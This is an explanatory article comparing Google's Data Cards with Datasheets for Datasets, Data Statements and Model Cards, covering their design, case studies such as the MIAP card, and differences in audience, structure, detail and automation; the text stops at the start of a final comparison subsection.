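# Data Cards compared with Datasheets for Datasets, Data Statements and Model Cards

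## What were Datasheets, Data Statements and Model Cards designed to do?

A machine-learning model learns from a dataset, a collection of examples such as photographs, sentences or medical records. Dataset documentation explains where the data came from, who appears in it and what it is fit for, so that people unfamiliar with the dataset can understand it. Data Cards are one format for this documentation, which Google researchers Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson described in *Data Cards* (2022). There were already three related formats: datasheets, for datasets of any kind; data statements, for language datasets; and model cards, which document a trained model instead of its data. These three appeared between March 2018 and January 2019 and address much the same problem.

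A model inherits the gaps and skews in its training data, and if the dataset is undocumented, the model's users can seldom see them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) argues that a model will probably perform badly where conditions differ from those in its training data. Its first draft cites a finding that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender were almost faultless on light-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33 percent of darker-skinned women. Problems in language data can be less visible. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) describes a program for judging the tone of text that scored reviews of Mexican restaurants lower than other reviews with similar star ratings. In the text from which the program had learned its vocabulary, the word "Mexican" often appeared near negative words. Knowing that this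 text came from the general web was key to diagnosing the problem.

### Datasheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* adapts a practice from electronics. Even a cheap resistor comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, which an engineer can consult before building the part into a circuit. The first draft, which Gebru and her coauthors posted in March 2018, proposed a document of three to five pages to accompany public datasets, pretrained models and commercial APIs (services through which a customer's software can call a company's model). They then revised the proposal for about two years and narrowed it to datasets. The final version appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in December 2021.

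That version contains 57 questions, seven of which invite further comments. They fall into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution, and maintenance. One question about collection is "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?" A creator who answers yes should also reproduce the wording people agreed to. Under uses, the creator has to say whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for. Other questions concern who paid for the work, what crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) earned, and who will correct errors after release.

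Datasheets for Datasets aims to give people who choose and use a dataset enough information to make an informed choice and avoid accidental misuse. It also aims to have dataset creators reflect carefully on assumptions, risks and likely uses. To encourage this reflection, Gebru and colleagues say creators should read the questions on composition and collection before gathering any data, and answer them once they have finished. Creators who know in advance that the datasheet includes a question about crowdworkers' pay, for example, can still change the pay. Gebru and colleagues also rejected automatic completion of datasheets because they wanted creators to do this reflection.

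The authors revised the questions after trials with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to answer just yes or no, so the authors reworded the questions to prompt descriptions. They also took the questions in a separate section on legal and ethical considerations and moved them to the sections on the relevant stages of the dataset's life, because teams were more willing to answer them there. Then, on lawyers' advice, they replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones that a creator can answer without making a legal judgment.

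Datasheets for Datasets also tries its questions on two well-known datasets that its authors had not made, one of faces and one of film reviews, chosen because their documentation was unusually good. Even so, the datasheet for the film reviews lists some answers as unknown. A datasheet written afterwards by outsiders can inform readers up to a point, but it comes too late to make the creators think while they are building the dataset. The paper does not present datasheets as a cure for bias, because creators cannot foresee every use, and finding a skew often takes demographic labels that they do not have and, for privacy reasons, perhaps should not collect.

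### Data statements

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Batya Friedman, an information scientist, both of the University of Washington, borrowed from psychology and medicine, where researchers report who took part in a study. A doctor reading about a drug trial needs to know who the participants were to judge whether the results apply to a particular patient. Papers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, very rarely described the people behind their data in detail. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of papers from two conferences, held in 2009 and 2015, in which between 33 and 81 percent of papers did not name the language studied, which always appeared to be English.

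The first version of the data statement has nine elements:

- Curation rationale: which texts the dataset holds and why its makers chose them.
- Language variety: a standard code such as en-US, plus a description in prose, for example English as people speak it in Palo Alto, California.
- Speaker demographic: age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, the number of speakers, and any disordered speech.
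- Annotator demographic: much the same facts about the people who labelled or transcribed the data, plus their training.
- Speech situation: time and place, whether the language was spoken, signed or written, how spontaneous it was, and for what audience.
- Text characteristics: genre and topic.
- Recording quality, for audio and video.
- Other relevant information.
- Provenance appendix: the data statements of any older datasets from which the makers built this one.

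Bender and Friedman say each dataset should have a long-form data statement covering all of this, either in the paper that introduces the dataset or in the documentation of a system that uses it. Every later paper that uses the dataset to train, tune or test a system should include a short form of 60 to 100 words that points to the long one. They want this repetition because it makes researchers reconsider whether the data suits the task. They estimate that writing a data statement takes no more than two or three hours, not counting the time needed to collect the information. They base this estimate on two worked examples, one for a dataset that Friedman had helped to create.

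The schema describes speakers and annotators separately because the two groups can distort a system in different ways. A "speaker" is anyone who produced language in the dataset, in writing or aloud. A program trained on a dataset with few speakers of some variety of English will tend to handle that variety badly. Annotators' own experience of language affects the labels they assign, so they may misjudge what a speaker meant even where the dataset represents that speaker's community well.

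One of the worked examples shows how much this can matter. It describes labels for about 19,000 tweets collected for research on automatic hate speech detection. Nobody had asked the holders of the more than 1,500 accounts for demographic details, so the data statement gives estimates and marks them as such. The annotators included 1,065 crowdworkers, for whom only the country of residence is recorded, and 16 experts, 13 of them women, recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism. Only one of the 16 experts had English as a native language, although the tweets were in English. About 23 percent of the tweets were reactions to a single Australian television programme, *My Kitchen Rules*. Anyone planning to use this collection to detect hate speech in general would want to know both facts, and would struggle to work out the experts' native languages from the tweets and labels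 alone.

The main stated aim of data statements is to reduce bias in language technology, above all what Bender and Friedman call emergent bias, which arises when a system designed for one population is applied to another. In their invented example, a hospital in the American Midwest builds a program that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The program performs poorly there because one component, a language identifier built by someone else, was trained on edited American and British English and discards most of the Abuja tweets as "not English". With a data statement for that component, the Nigerian staff could have noticed the mismatch before installing the program. The scenario is plausible, but it depends on someone at the hospital reading the statement and drawing the right inference, and Bender and Friedman do not test whether people do.

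In May 2020 Bender, Friedman and Angelina McMillan-Major ran a three-day online workshop on writing data statements, where 38 practitioners from 16 countries worked on 29 datasets. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) report in *Data Statements* that participants put general introductions in the curation rationale, because it came first and there was nowhere else to put them. Participants with translation data had to describe two languages on a form designed for one. Some used the recording quality element for unrelated problems, such as errors in scanned text or dead links. The authors then compared their revised draft with datasheets, question by question, to look for remaining gaps.

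Version 2 of Data Statements, released as a guide in 2021, has 15 elements. Seven are new: a header, an executive summary (which replaces the short form), preprocessing and data formatting, limitations, metadata, disclosures and ethical review, and a glossary. Speech situation and text characteristics became one element, and recording quality became the broader "capture quality".

McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, describe the third version, which has 17 elements. It adds distribution and maintenance, the last two headings in a datasheet, and replaces "speaker" with "language user", which includes people who sign. The larger change is that version 3 is for planning a dataset as well as describing one. It grew out of McMillan-Major's doctoral research on what documentation can learn from Deaf and Indigenous communities.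 Creators should start drafting before they collect any data and consult the communities concerned, for example about which demographic categories make sense locally. Over six years, data statements had moved closer to datasheets in what they cover and in requiring creators to start early.

### Model cards

A model trained on a well-documented dataset may still work poorly for some people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) therefore proposed a record of one to two pages to accompany each released model. The record is meant to make clear what the model is for and to discourage its use where it does not fit. The paper likens the record to TRIPOD, a reporting standard in medicine. The paper's central demand is that the record break down the model's results by group, which also follows a medical precedent. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring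 drug companies to break down trial results by groups such as age, race and gender.

The nine sections of a model card are model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Factors are things that might make the model's performance vary, including groups of people, instruments such as the type of camera, and surroundings such as poor light. The quantitative analyses give the model's results separately for each factor and for combinations of factors.

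Mitchell and colleagues use a 1976 lawsuit to explain the need to evaluate models on combinations of groups, such as Black women. Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The court saw no discrimination because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. By considering women and Black employees separately, the court missed that the company had shut out Black women. Similarly, a model's average performance across all users, or across all women, can hide failures for a smaller group.

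One of the paper's two example cards documents a program that detects smiles in photographs. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on a public collection of celebrity portraits and reported four error rates, with confidence intervals, by age, by gender and by the two together. Men had a higher false negative rate than women, meaning that the program missed a larger share of the men who were smiling. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than other groups, meaning that when the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong more often. This second pattern appeared only in the breakdown by age and gender together. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the program may be unsuitable for a diverse audience, and that it would work best where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out, as in an application that picks out "fun moments" from an album.

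The same card also shows that a model card can break down performance only as finely as the evaluation dataset allows. It has no results by skin type, a known source of unequal errors in such programs, because the portraits were not labeled for it. Annotators labeled age and gender by appearance, with only two options for each, so a reader who wants to know how far to trust those groups has to look at how the labels were made.

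Partly for that reason, Mitchell and colleagues describe model cards as complements to dataset documentation. They suggest accompanying each card with a datasheet, data statement or similar document for the model's data, which would cover details such as annotators' instructions and pay. Companies often keep training data secret, so the card's own section on it may have to be brief. In that case, Mitchell and colleagues ask for at least the distribution of groups in the data. They concede that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and they recommend outside audits as well.

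Overlapping authorship partly explains why these proposals fit together. Timnit Gebru, first author of the datasheets paper, also co-wrote the model cards paper. Andrew Zaldivar co-wrote the model cards paper too, and later wrote the Data Cards paper with Pushkarna and Kjartansson. Bender and Friedman developed data statements separately, and regarded datasheets as a parallel proposal that had converged on theirs. Before the Data Cards paper, Google researchers had released a "data card" with Open Images, a large collection of labelled photographs. Gebru and colleagues describe it as a lightweight version of a datasheet. Pushkarna and colleagues present Data Cards as a complement to all three earlier formats.

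## How does a Data Card work, and what do its authors say it adds?

Participants in studies by Pushkarna and colleagues commonly found dataset documentation opaque because it was dense and technical and assumed a specialist's background. This also affected decisions, because when people in a group differ in expertise, whoever understands the dataset best tends to decide, and colleagues who know about law, policy or the people in the data leave it to "the expert". Pushkarna and her coauthors designed Data Cards as structured summaries that everyone in such a group could use.

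*Data Cards: Purposeful and Transparent Dataset Documentation for Responsible AI* describes a Data Card as a boundary object, sociologists' term for an artifact that different groups can each use in their own way while working together. An engineer might read a card to decide whether a dataset suits a new model, while a policy specialist might read the same card to see whom the data represents.

### Development

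The authors developed the format at Google over 24 months. They worked with 12 teams of four to more than 20 people to write 22 cards for datasets of images, text, tables, video and audio. Meanwhile, a focus group of nine people from outside the company, with backgrounds in fields such as law, policy and design, filled in questionnaires about transparency and wrote comments on printed drafts. The authors drew on these discussions to define transparency as a plain-language explanation of what something is, what it does and why.

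The same questions kept recurring across the 12 teams' cards, so the authors merged them into one template covering 31 themes. They then surveyed 191 employees about which themes mattered most. The answers varied with people's jobs and the type of data, but the paper does not give the rankings. The authors also ran a three-day study in which 30 experts from 16 teams could not name any excellent documentation but quickly produced examples of bad documentation. This persuaded the authors that people needed criteria for judging a document separately from the dataset it describes.

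Apart from the focus group, nearly all of this research took place inside one very large company, where many teams share datasets and ethics reviewers check them before release. A university laboratory with a single dataset may need something different. Pushkarna and colleagues call for studies with more participants from several industries.

### Readers, objectives and principles

The authors divide the people around a dataset into three groups. Producers make, document and maintain the dataset. Agents read the card and decide how they or others may use the data. They include engineers who train models on the data, as well as reviewers and lawyers who may never open it. Users are the people who use the resulting products. Producers tended to assume that the typical reader had deep technical knowledge and experience of similar data, but few agents did.

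Data Cards are for agents. Pushkarna and colleagues expect agents to have access to technical expertise even if they lack it themselves, and recommend giving users separate explanations inside products. The intended audience is therefore wider than data specialists but does not include the general public. People whose photographs or words are in a dataset fit awkwardly into this scheme. Pushkarna and colleagues count them as producers, because they are a source of data, and also as users if a product collected the data from them.

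The authors set four objectives for a card:

- It should be consistent, so that readers can compare datasets of different kinds.
- It should be comprehensive. To achieve this, producers should write it while they build the dataset, and give each question to the person best placed to answer it.
- It should be intelligible and concise. The least experienced reader should be able to follow it, and experts should be able to find more detail.
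- It should explain what is uncertain. Workshop participants considered "known unknowns" as important as known facts. If an answer is simply missing, a reader cannot tell whether the information is secret or nobody has it.

They also give five design principles. A card should be flexible enough to describe any dataset, including one that is still growing. It should be modular, or made of self-contained parts, and extensible, so that teams can add or rearrange those parts. It should be accessible, with several levels of detail, and "content-agnostic", or able to hold charts, code and images as well as text.

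Some of these aims conflict. The more a team adapts the template to its own dataset, the harder the result is to compare with other cards. The authors accept that no single template can suit every dataset, so they also standardise how teams devise and arrange new questions. They present this method for generating templates as their main advance on earlier formats. They say it should produce documents that people from different fields and with different skills can read, and that a large organisation can apply it to many datasets.

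### Building a card

A Data Card consists of blocks. Each block has a title, a question and a space for the answer, and may also have instructions. The answer space can hold a list of options, a table or a suggested format, which shows producers how much detail to give. On a finished card, usually only the title and the answer remain.

Related blocks form a row, and rows form a titled section. Answers become more detailed along the row, from left to right or in whichever direction the card's language is read, so a reader can get a general idea from the first block.

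The 31 themes include the dataset's funding, original sources, intended uses, labelling methods and known skews. Less obvious themes include the rules for deleting data, the performance of models already trained on it, and the specialist knowledge a reader needs. The full template in Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook*, an online toolkit, arranges the questions in 15 sections, the last of which is a free space for reflections. The blank template fills about 30 pages of the paper's appendix, but teams can leave out whatever does not apply. The two finished cards in the same appendix are five and three pages long.

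When a team adds a new theme, it should write questions at three levels of detail, which the authors call telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. They demonstrate this with sensitive facts about people:

- A telescope is an overview question that could apply to many datasets, such as "Does this dataset contain Sensitive Human Attributes?" The producer picks from a list that includes race, gender, language and disability. The answers also serve as tags for searching a large collection of cards.
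- A periscope asks for technical detail about this dataset. For each attribute on the list, did the team collect it on purpose, or could somebody infer it from the data? Other periscopes ask for sizes, sources or statistics, and software can often fill in the numbers.
- A microscope asks about human decisions and reasons. Why does the dataset include these attributes, and how might that affect its use?

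Telescope questions were the easiest to answer but the least useful to readers. Periscope questions helped agents judge quickly whether a dataset might suit their purpose. Producers found microscope questions hardest, because they had to put into words what they knew but had never written down. The answers to microscope questions helped readers assess risks, and sometimes showed producers how to build a better dataset.

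A team can write good questions at all three levels and still consider a topic at only one point in the dataset's life. To prevent this, the authors devised a checklist called OFTEn, after the initials of its stages. The table shows a few of the questions it produces about consent.

| Stage | What the stage covers | A question about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Planning, sources and policies | Who set the terms? |
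| Factuals | Counts and other measurable facts | How many data points came with consent? |
| Transformations | Cleaning, filtering and labelling | When can people withdraw their consent? |
| Experience | Use in research or products | When must the team ask people again? |
| n=1 | Single examples | What does a consent form look like? |

The full version is a grid, with the stages down the side and "who", "what", "when", "where" and "why" across the top. A team can use it to think of questions before writing a card, or to look for gaps in a finished one. The Experience stage also gives agents a place to report problems they find after release, so a card can grow as people use the dataset.

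### Rating a finished card

At first, the authors assigned two reviewers to each new card. The reviewers did not know the dataset, but they usually knew its field or were used to handling data. Their comments were often speculative, and producers could do little with them. The authors therefore worked with specialists at the company to collect 98 concepts that people use in judging datasets and documentation. They set aside 21 about usability and user experience, and sorted the rest into 20 clusters and finally into five "dimensions":

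- accountability: whether the producers show ownership, reflection and systematic decisions;
- utility or use: whether readers can tell if the dataset suits their task;
- quality: whether the card conveys how rigorous and complete the dataset is;
- impact or consequences of use: what good and bad outcomes readers should expect;
- risk and recommendations: whether readers learn of known risks and limitations, and of alternatives.

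Reviewers rate a card on each dimension from "Poor" to "Outstanding", give evidence for the rating and suggest improvements. One reviewer rated a card "Average" for utility because it explained how to get the dataset but not what to use it for. The card named the model that the dataset was meant to evaluate without explaining what the model did. The reviewer suggested explaining the model and adding more examples of suitable uses, which a producer could act on straight away. Several reviewers said they felt more confident in their assessments, though the authors did not measure whether the assessments had become more accurate.

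### The MIAP card

One of the paper's two case studies is a card for MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People), a dataset of 100,000 images from Open Images with 454,331 boxes marking where people appear. Schumann and Ricco explain in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations* (2021) that the original annotations left some people out. For example, an annotator asked to draw boxes around girls would not draw one around a boy in the same picture. For MIAP, annotators drew boxes around everyone and labelled each box with the person's perceived gender and age range. Researchers can use these labels to test whether a program that finds people in photographs works equally well for different groups.

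The first version of the card, by Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) in *Open Images Extended*, appeared in June 2021, and the paper's appendix reproduces a revision from that November. The revised card's overview lists three values for the perceived gender label: predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine and unknown. The section on labelling reports 100,672 feminine boxes, 174,047 masculine and 179,612 unknown, which makes "unknown" the largest group, at 39.5 percent of all boxes.

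The card also gives the annotators' instructions, without which a reader might take these numbers as a sign of poor work. Annotators were told to judge from visual cues alone and to choose "unknown" if they were unsure. Anyone labelled "young" also automatically received "unknown" for gender. There are 28,806 boxes with that age label, so this rule alone accounts for about 16 percent of the unknown genders. The card contains both the rule and the count, but readers have to make the connection themselves.

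The section on human attributes explains why the dataset labels gender. Schumann and colleagues write that nobody can identify a person's gender from a photograph, and that gender expression varies between cultures and over time. Some labels will therefore conflict with how people see themselves. They kept the labels because, taken together, they give a rough idea of whether a model performs differently for people who present their gender differently. The card permits this kind of testing but prohibits using the dataset to build programs that classify people by gender or age. In their announcement, Schumann and Ricco add that, outside fairness research, the risks of such programs outweigh any potential benefits.

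Writing the card also led the team to investigate its data further. Google's internal reviewers, who had recommended the Data Card, noticed when they read it that about 40 percent of the age labels were "unknown". They could not tell whether this was acceptable, and asked what criteria the annotators had used. Such levels turned out to be fairly typical of this kind of dataset, and the team attributed them to the many tiny boxes. About 30 percent of all boxes covered less than 1 percent of the image.

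The producers then added a section on box sizes, with charts. Among boxes where both age and gender were unknown, 48.5 percent covered less than 1 percent of the image, compared with 17.2 percent of boxes where both were known. Size clearly matters, but it cannot fully explain the unknowns, since just over half of the boxes with both unknown were larger than that. In the card, they also mention people who are partly hidden from view.

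The paper describes MIAP as having 100,000 boxes over 30,000 images, which does not match the card in its appendix. The 100,000 figure seems to include only the boxes that MIAP added to Open Images. The card lists almost 100,000 of these, in 30,474 images.

### The Wikipedia biographies

The second case study began when a team of software engineers and a product manager noticed that some models were using names to guess people's gender. Earlier datasets had too few names that were uncommon in English or came from outside America. To evaluate translation, the team built a more geographically diverse set of Wikipedia biographies. It wrote a Data Card because it feared others would misunderstand how the dataset defined gender.

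The documentation took about 20 hours, far more than Bender and Friedman estimated for a data statement, though their estimate excluded the time spent gathering information. While writing the card, the team reconsidered how it had selected and reviewed the biographies. This delayed the project but, in the authors' view, improved the dataset. Experts who discussed the card with the team pointed out that gender was hard to determine from the biographies. The team settled on "perceived gender", based on gendered words in the text. The labels were "masculine", "feminine" and, for biographies of groups, "neutral".

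Both teams started their cards after building their datasets, contrary to the advice of Pushkarna and her coauthors, and both felt that starting late made the work seem much greater. The biographies team noted that some comments on the card were really about the dataset and would have been useful at the design stage. In both cases, documentation prompted people to ask good questions. But the authors advised the MIAP team on its card, and a designer worked with the biographies team, so it is hard to separate the effect of the format from that of expert help. The authors call their evidence "qualitative and anecdotal".

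### Other documents called data cards

Google used the name "data card" for Open Images before the paper was published, and Pushkarna and colleagues cite a 2020 card for an extension of that collection as their first release. They say other organisations then adopted "similar constructs", including the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, Hugging Face (a platform where people share models and datasets) and GEM (a project for evaluating programs that generate text).

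The Hugging Face and GEM documents also have another origin. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, call both "data cards" and report that they built the templates from data statements and model cards. They cite the Data Cards Playbook only as related work. The 2024 guide to data statements by McMillan-Major and Bender uses the name "Data Cards" only for these templates, and traces them to data statements and datasheets. Its list of documentation toolkits does not include the Google format.

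These accounts are compatible, because Pushkarna and her coauthors say only that the other cards came later, not that their makers copied Google's. GEM's cards later became more like Google's. *The Data Cards Playbook* (Pushkarna and Zaldivar, 2022) reports that the GEM team used activities from the Playbook to improve its cards, and built an interactive form around telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. Hugging Face now calls its documentation pages "dataset cards". A reference to "data cards" may therefore mean a format other than Google's.

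### The Data Cards Playbook

A team that downloads the template still has to decide who its readers are and what they need to know. The Data Cards Playbook is a set of materials for working this out. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Nanas (2021), in *Data Cards Playbook*, date its first publication to March 2021, and Google launched a fuller version in November 2022 with 33 group activities. It has four modules:

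- Ask: a team agrees with its readers on what transparency means and creates a template.
- Inspect: the team tests the template on real datasets and looks for gaps.
- Answer: the team fills in the template, with advice on difficult questions.
- Audit: the team evaluates the finished card before publishing it.

*The Data Cards Playbook*, from Google's research group PAIR, includes a worksheet for comparing a finished card with the dataset's existing documentation to identify what the card adds. PAIR suggests that teams look for information that readers could not discover from the data, such as the reasons behind decisions or the alternatives that the producers considered and rejected.

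Pushkarna and Zaldivar describe a data operations team at Google that used its template from start to finish. The team used the card to take researchers' requests for datasets, track production, collect information from the companies that supplied annotations, and manage approvals. This is much closer to what the Data Cards paper recommends than either of the paper's case studies, where the card came last. Even so, Pushkarna and Zaldivar say the Playbook alone is not a comprehensive solution for fairness, accountability or transparency.

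On the Playbook's website, Google Research now calls the 2022 version "one historical example" of an approach to documentation and cautions that it may not reflect current approaches to Data Cards. The template and the four modules are still available there.

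## Where do the four formats really differ?

Pushkarna and her coauthors say Data Cards improve on earlier formats because teams can adapt them and people with different levels of expertise can read them. The earlier proposals already contained parts of both ideas. The clearest additions in Data Cards are a method for writing new questions and a layout that gives each topic its own overview. The table uses version 3 of data statements and the 2022 version of Data Cards.

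| | Datasheet | Data statement | Model card | Data Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object documented | Dataset | Language dataset | Trained model | Dataset |
| Intended readers | Creators and users of datasets; possibly policymakers and affected people | Researchers, regulators, buyers, affected communities | Developers, policymakers, buyers, affected individuals | Agents with access to technical expertise |
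| Unit of structure | Question | Element | Section | Block |
| Length | 57 questions; three to five pages in the first proposal | No set length, plus a summary of 60 to 100 words | One to two pages | 31 themes; published examples of three and five pages |
| Domain | Any | Language, with adaptation possible | Any, but mainly models that affect people | Any |
| Automation | Opposed | Opposed, apart from standard language codes | No position | For statistics, but not for reasons |

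### Readers

Pushkarna and colleagues say a Data Card should communicate first with the reader who has the least "proficiency", which they define as comfort with data combined with knowledge of the dataset's field. Yet they restrict the cards to readers with access to technical expertise. The two aims are compatible if the cards have the more modest goal of serving someone like a company lawyer, who can ask an engineer for help, rather than everyone.

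The Data Cards list of agents extends beyond companies to investigative journalists and community representatives, who may evaluate a dataset without ever using it. But a person harmed by a product that relies on the data counts as a user, and Data Cards are not intended for users, although one person can belong to several groups at once.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people affected by a model could use its card to understand how the model works or to "pursue remedies". Their own card for the smile detector would be hard for these readers to follow because it reports false discovery rates with confidence intervals from bootstrap resampling. Mitchell and colleagues leave the question of how different readers interpret the cards to future research.

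In their guide to data statements, McMillan-Major and Bender give the most practical advice on reaching a wider audience. They tell writers to expect readers from affected communities, as well as regulators, buyers and researchers in fields such as law. Writers should publish the statement in the languages of the dataset, check that blind readers can use it, and define technical terms in the glossary, partly to help affected people hold someone accountable for harm. It is unknown whether these readers can use a data statement. In their paper on version 2, McMillan-Major and colleagues say their work had mainly involved dataset creators, and they list readability for non-technical people as an open question.

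The same paper describes datasheets as "intended for experts", but Gebru and colleagues did not limit them that way. They say datasheets may be valuable to creators and users of datasets, and also to policymakers, consumer advocates, people whose data is in the dataset, and communities affected by the resulting models. They were also concerned that developers who are not experts are more likely to misuse a dataset by accident. Some of the questions do assume technical knowledge, such as one about how to split the data for training and testing. Of the four proposals, only the one for Data Cards explicitly restricts who should use the format.

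### Layers and blocks

Bender and Friedman proposed a short form of the data statement, which offered a simple kind of layered reading four years before the Data Cards paper. In version 3, the equivalent summary gives a one-sentence reason for the dataset, the language varieties it contains and its size, so that readers can decide whether the dataset might suit their needs. Pushkarna and her coauthors designed the overview section of their Data Card template for much the same purpose. Producers can copy that section into another document, such as a model card, and link to the full Data Card.

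A data statement has one summary for the whole document, whereas a Data Card moves from overview to detail within each topic. Pushkarna and colleagues took the Data Card's arrangement from a principle for designing visual displays of information: "overview first, zoom-and-filter, details-on-demand". A reviewer can see from the first block about access that the dataset is open to everyone, move on, and then read everything in the row about sensitive attributes.

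Datasheets also contain questions at several levels of detail, though often within a single prompt. For example, creators have to say whether the dataset identifies any subpopulations, such as age groups, and if so, how it identifies them and how large they are. In the Data Cards paper's terms, this is a telescope question followed by periscope questions. Another prompt asks for recommended data splits and the rationale behind them, which adds a microscope question. Creators whose data does not relate to people can skip a set of questions, and telescope questions in Data Cards allow the same kind of shortcut.

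The Data Cards paper adds the rule that every new topic needs a question at each level, including one about reasons. In a datasheet, creators have to explain a decision only where Gebru and her coauthors asked about it.

Data Cards are divided into blocks, which makes them easy to rearrange but also makes it easy to introduce errors or lose useful questions. Producers at Google often saved work by copying a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template. They sometimes kept answers that were wrong for the new dataset, and any errors in the first card spread to the copies. Producers also deleted or reworded questions. Teams who later copied those cards could not recover deleted questions that were relevant to their own data, and updating the copies to match a revised template took a lot of work. Pushkarna and colleagues attribute part of the problem to their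 use of Google Docs, and call for a more principled way of adapting templates while keeping cards comparable.

### General and specific formats

Pushkarna and her coauthors contrast the adaptable design of Data Cards with two earlier approaches. They accurately call data statements domain-specific. They also say that people have "prescriptively adopted" datasheets, but the only source they cite for this claim about use is the original datasheets proposal. Gebru and colleagues say there that their questions are not meant to be "complete or prescriptive", and they expect creators to omit questions that do not apply and modify others to suit their field or organisation. Mitchell and colleagues likewise allow teams to tailor the sections of a model card.

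Still, Gebru and her coauthors give little guidance on how to make these changes. They name a few things every datasheet should cover, such as who made the dataset, why, and what resources it took, and leave the rest to the team. The scopes and the OFTEn checklist in Data Cards give teams a procedure to follow.

The Data Card template also covers some cases that Gebru and colleagues left for others to work out. For instance, they noted that their questions might not suit constantly changing data, where the number of records per second may be more informative than the total. The template has separate options for data collected once, data that arrives continuously and data updated at intervals, along with fields for the update schedule and the number of records affected.

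McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman argue that focusing on language data alone let them ask about relevant details, such as dialect and genre, and describe speakers and annotators separately. It also made their advice more concrete, which they think makes data statements easier to write and understand.

A general template can miss details such as dialect. The data statements guide tells writers to replace a vague term like "American English" with a more precise one, such as "Northeastern American English". In the Data Card template, language is one option in a list of human attributes, so a producer could select it and report how much of the data is in English without mentioning dialect. A careful team could add a question about dialect, but only if someone thought of it.

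To find out whether their specific format could be adapted, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman conducted a thought experiment with version 2. Each of them chose a type of data other than language:

- images used to detect motion;
- sensor readings used to train self-driving vehicles;
- electrical signals used to connect brains to machines.

They then agreed that 11 of the 15 elements would carry over to all three types, some with minor changes. The other four were language varieties, speaker demographic, annotator demographic, and speech situation and text characteristics. They concluded that a data statement would be a good starting point for documenting other kinds of data.

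This is reasonable, but the number 11 overstates how portable the format is. The elements that carry over include the header, the glossary and "other", which almost any document could use. Specialists in each new field would have to replace the most important part, the elements that make data statements distinctive, because those do not carry over. The authors were also judging their own format and did not write a data statement for any of the three types.

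Google seems to have reached a similar compromise, starting from a general template. On the Playbook's code page, Pushkarna and colleagues say their template can document "any possible dataset", but they also offer a separate template, Healthsheets, for healthcare data. When developing Data Cards, they put most questions about particular types of data in blocks that teams can add to the main template.

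Data statements and Data Cards both combine a general core with specialised questions, but differ mainly in who writes the specialised questions. Researchers who know a type of data write those for data statements once for everyone in the field, while each team using Data Cards can write its own. Shared questions seem better for common types of data, because they save work and make documents easier to compare. A team's own questions are useful for an unusual dataset inside a company, for which nobody else is likely to design a format.

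### Amount of detail

In a draft dated January 2020, Gebru and colleagues called the Open Images data card "a lightweight version of a datasheet" and gave Google's data cards as an example of recording less information so that documentation fits into a company's existing work. Google first published the Data Cards Playbook more than a year later, so both remarks describe an early card and are a poor guide to the 2022 template.

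The 31 themes in the later template cover much of the same ground as a datasheet, and some go further. The template has fields for how to delete the data and what must happen afterwards, whether it is safe to combine the dataset with others, and how well models trained on it have performed. It also covers regulatory compliance, which Gebru and her coauthors stopped, on legal advice, asking about directly. It may be easier to answer directly in a document for colleagues than in one for the public.

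A datasheet covers consent more thoroughly than the Data Card template does. Dataset creators have to say whether people knew about the data collection, agreed to it and can withdraw their consent. None of the template's 31 themes is specifically about consent. Pushkarna and colleagues use consent to demonstrate OFTEn, and a team that followed their example would produce more questions about consent than a datasheet contains. But a team that only filled in the template might give it much less attention.

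The Data Cards paper describes the three earlier formats as "longer-form and domain-specific", which is misleading because datasheets are for any kind of dataset, and a model card is supposed to be shorter than either example in the Data Cards paper. The length of a datasheet or Data Card depends heavily on the dataset and on how many questions the team leaves out.

### Automation

Gebru and colleagues accept that automatic documentation would be convenient but reject it because it would spare creators the reflection that datasheets are meant to encourage. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman similarly think that automating data statements, which several people at their workshop and elsewhere had suggested, would distance writers from their data.

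Pushkarna and her coauthors would automate part of a Data Card. Software can count records or calculate averages more accurately than a person, and can update the figures when the dataset changes. Producers often asked for this automation, but readers strongly opposed automating answers that contained assumptions or reasons. Pushkarna's team wants people to write those answers, and warns against transparency standards that are "wholly automated" or become checklists.

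All three groups want people to explain their own decisions, so they disagree less than they first appear to. They still differ on whether creators also need to produce the factual answers themselves in order to think about them. The MIAP card suggests that they may not. Its producers investigated the "unknown" age labels after reviewers noticed how many there were, and software could have supplied that number just as well. But this is only one case, and the number prompted reflection only because reviewers read the card closely.

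The disagreement is clearer over whether the documents should be designed for software to read. Pushkarna and colleagues want answers to telescope questions to work as tags, so that people can search hundreds of cards. McMillan-Major and her coauthors fear that designing data statements for software would make them harder for people to read, and prefer to leave searching to separate catalogue records. Their one exception is the standard code for each language, which would let software identify languages with few or no datasets.

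### One label in four documents

Suppose annotators have labelled the perceived gender of each person in a dataset of photographs. The four formats would lead their writers to record different things about this label.

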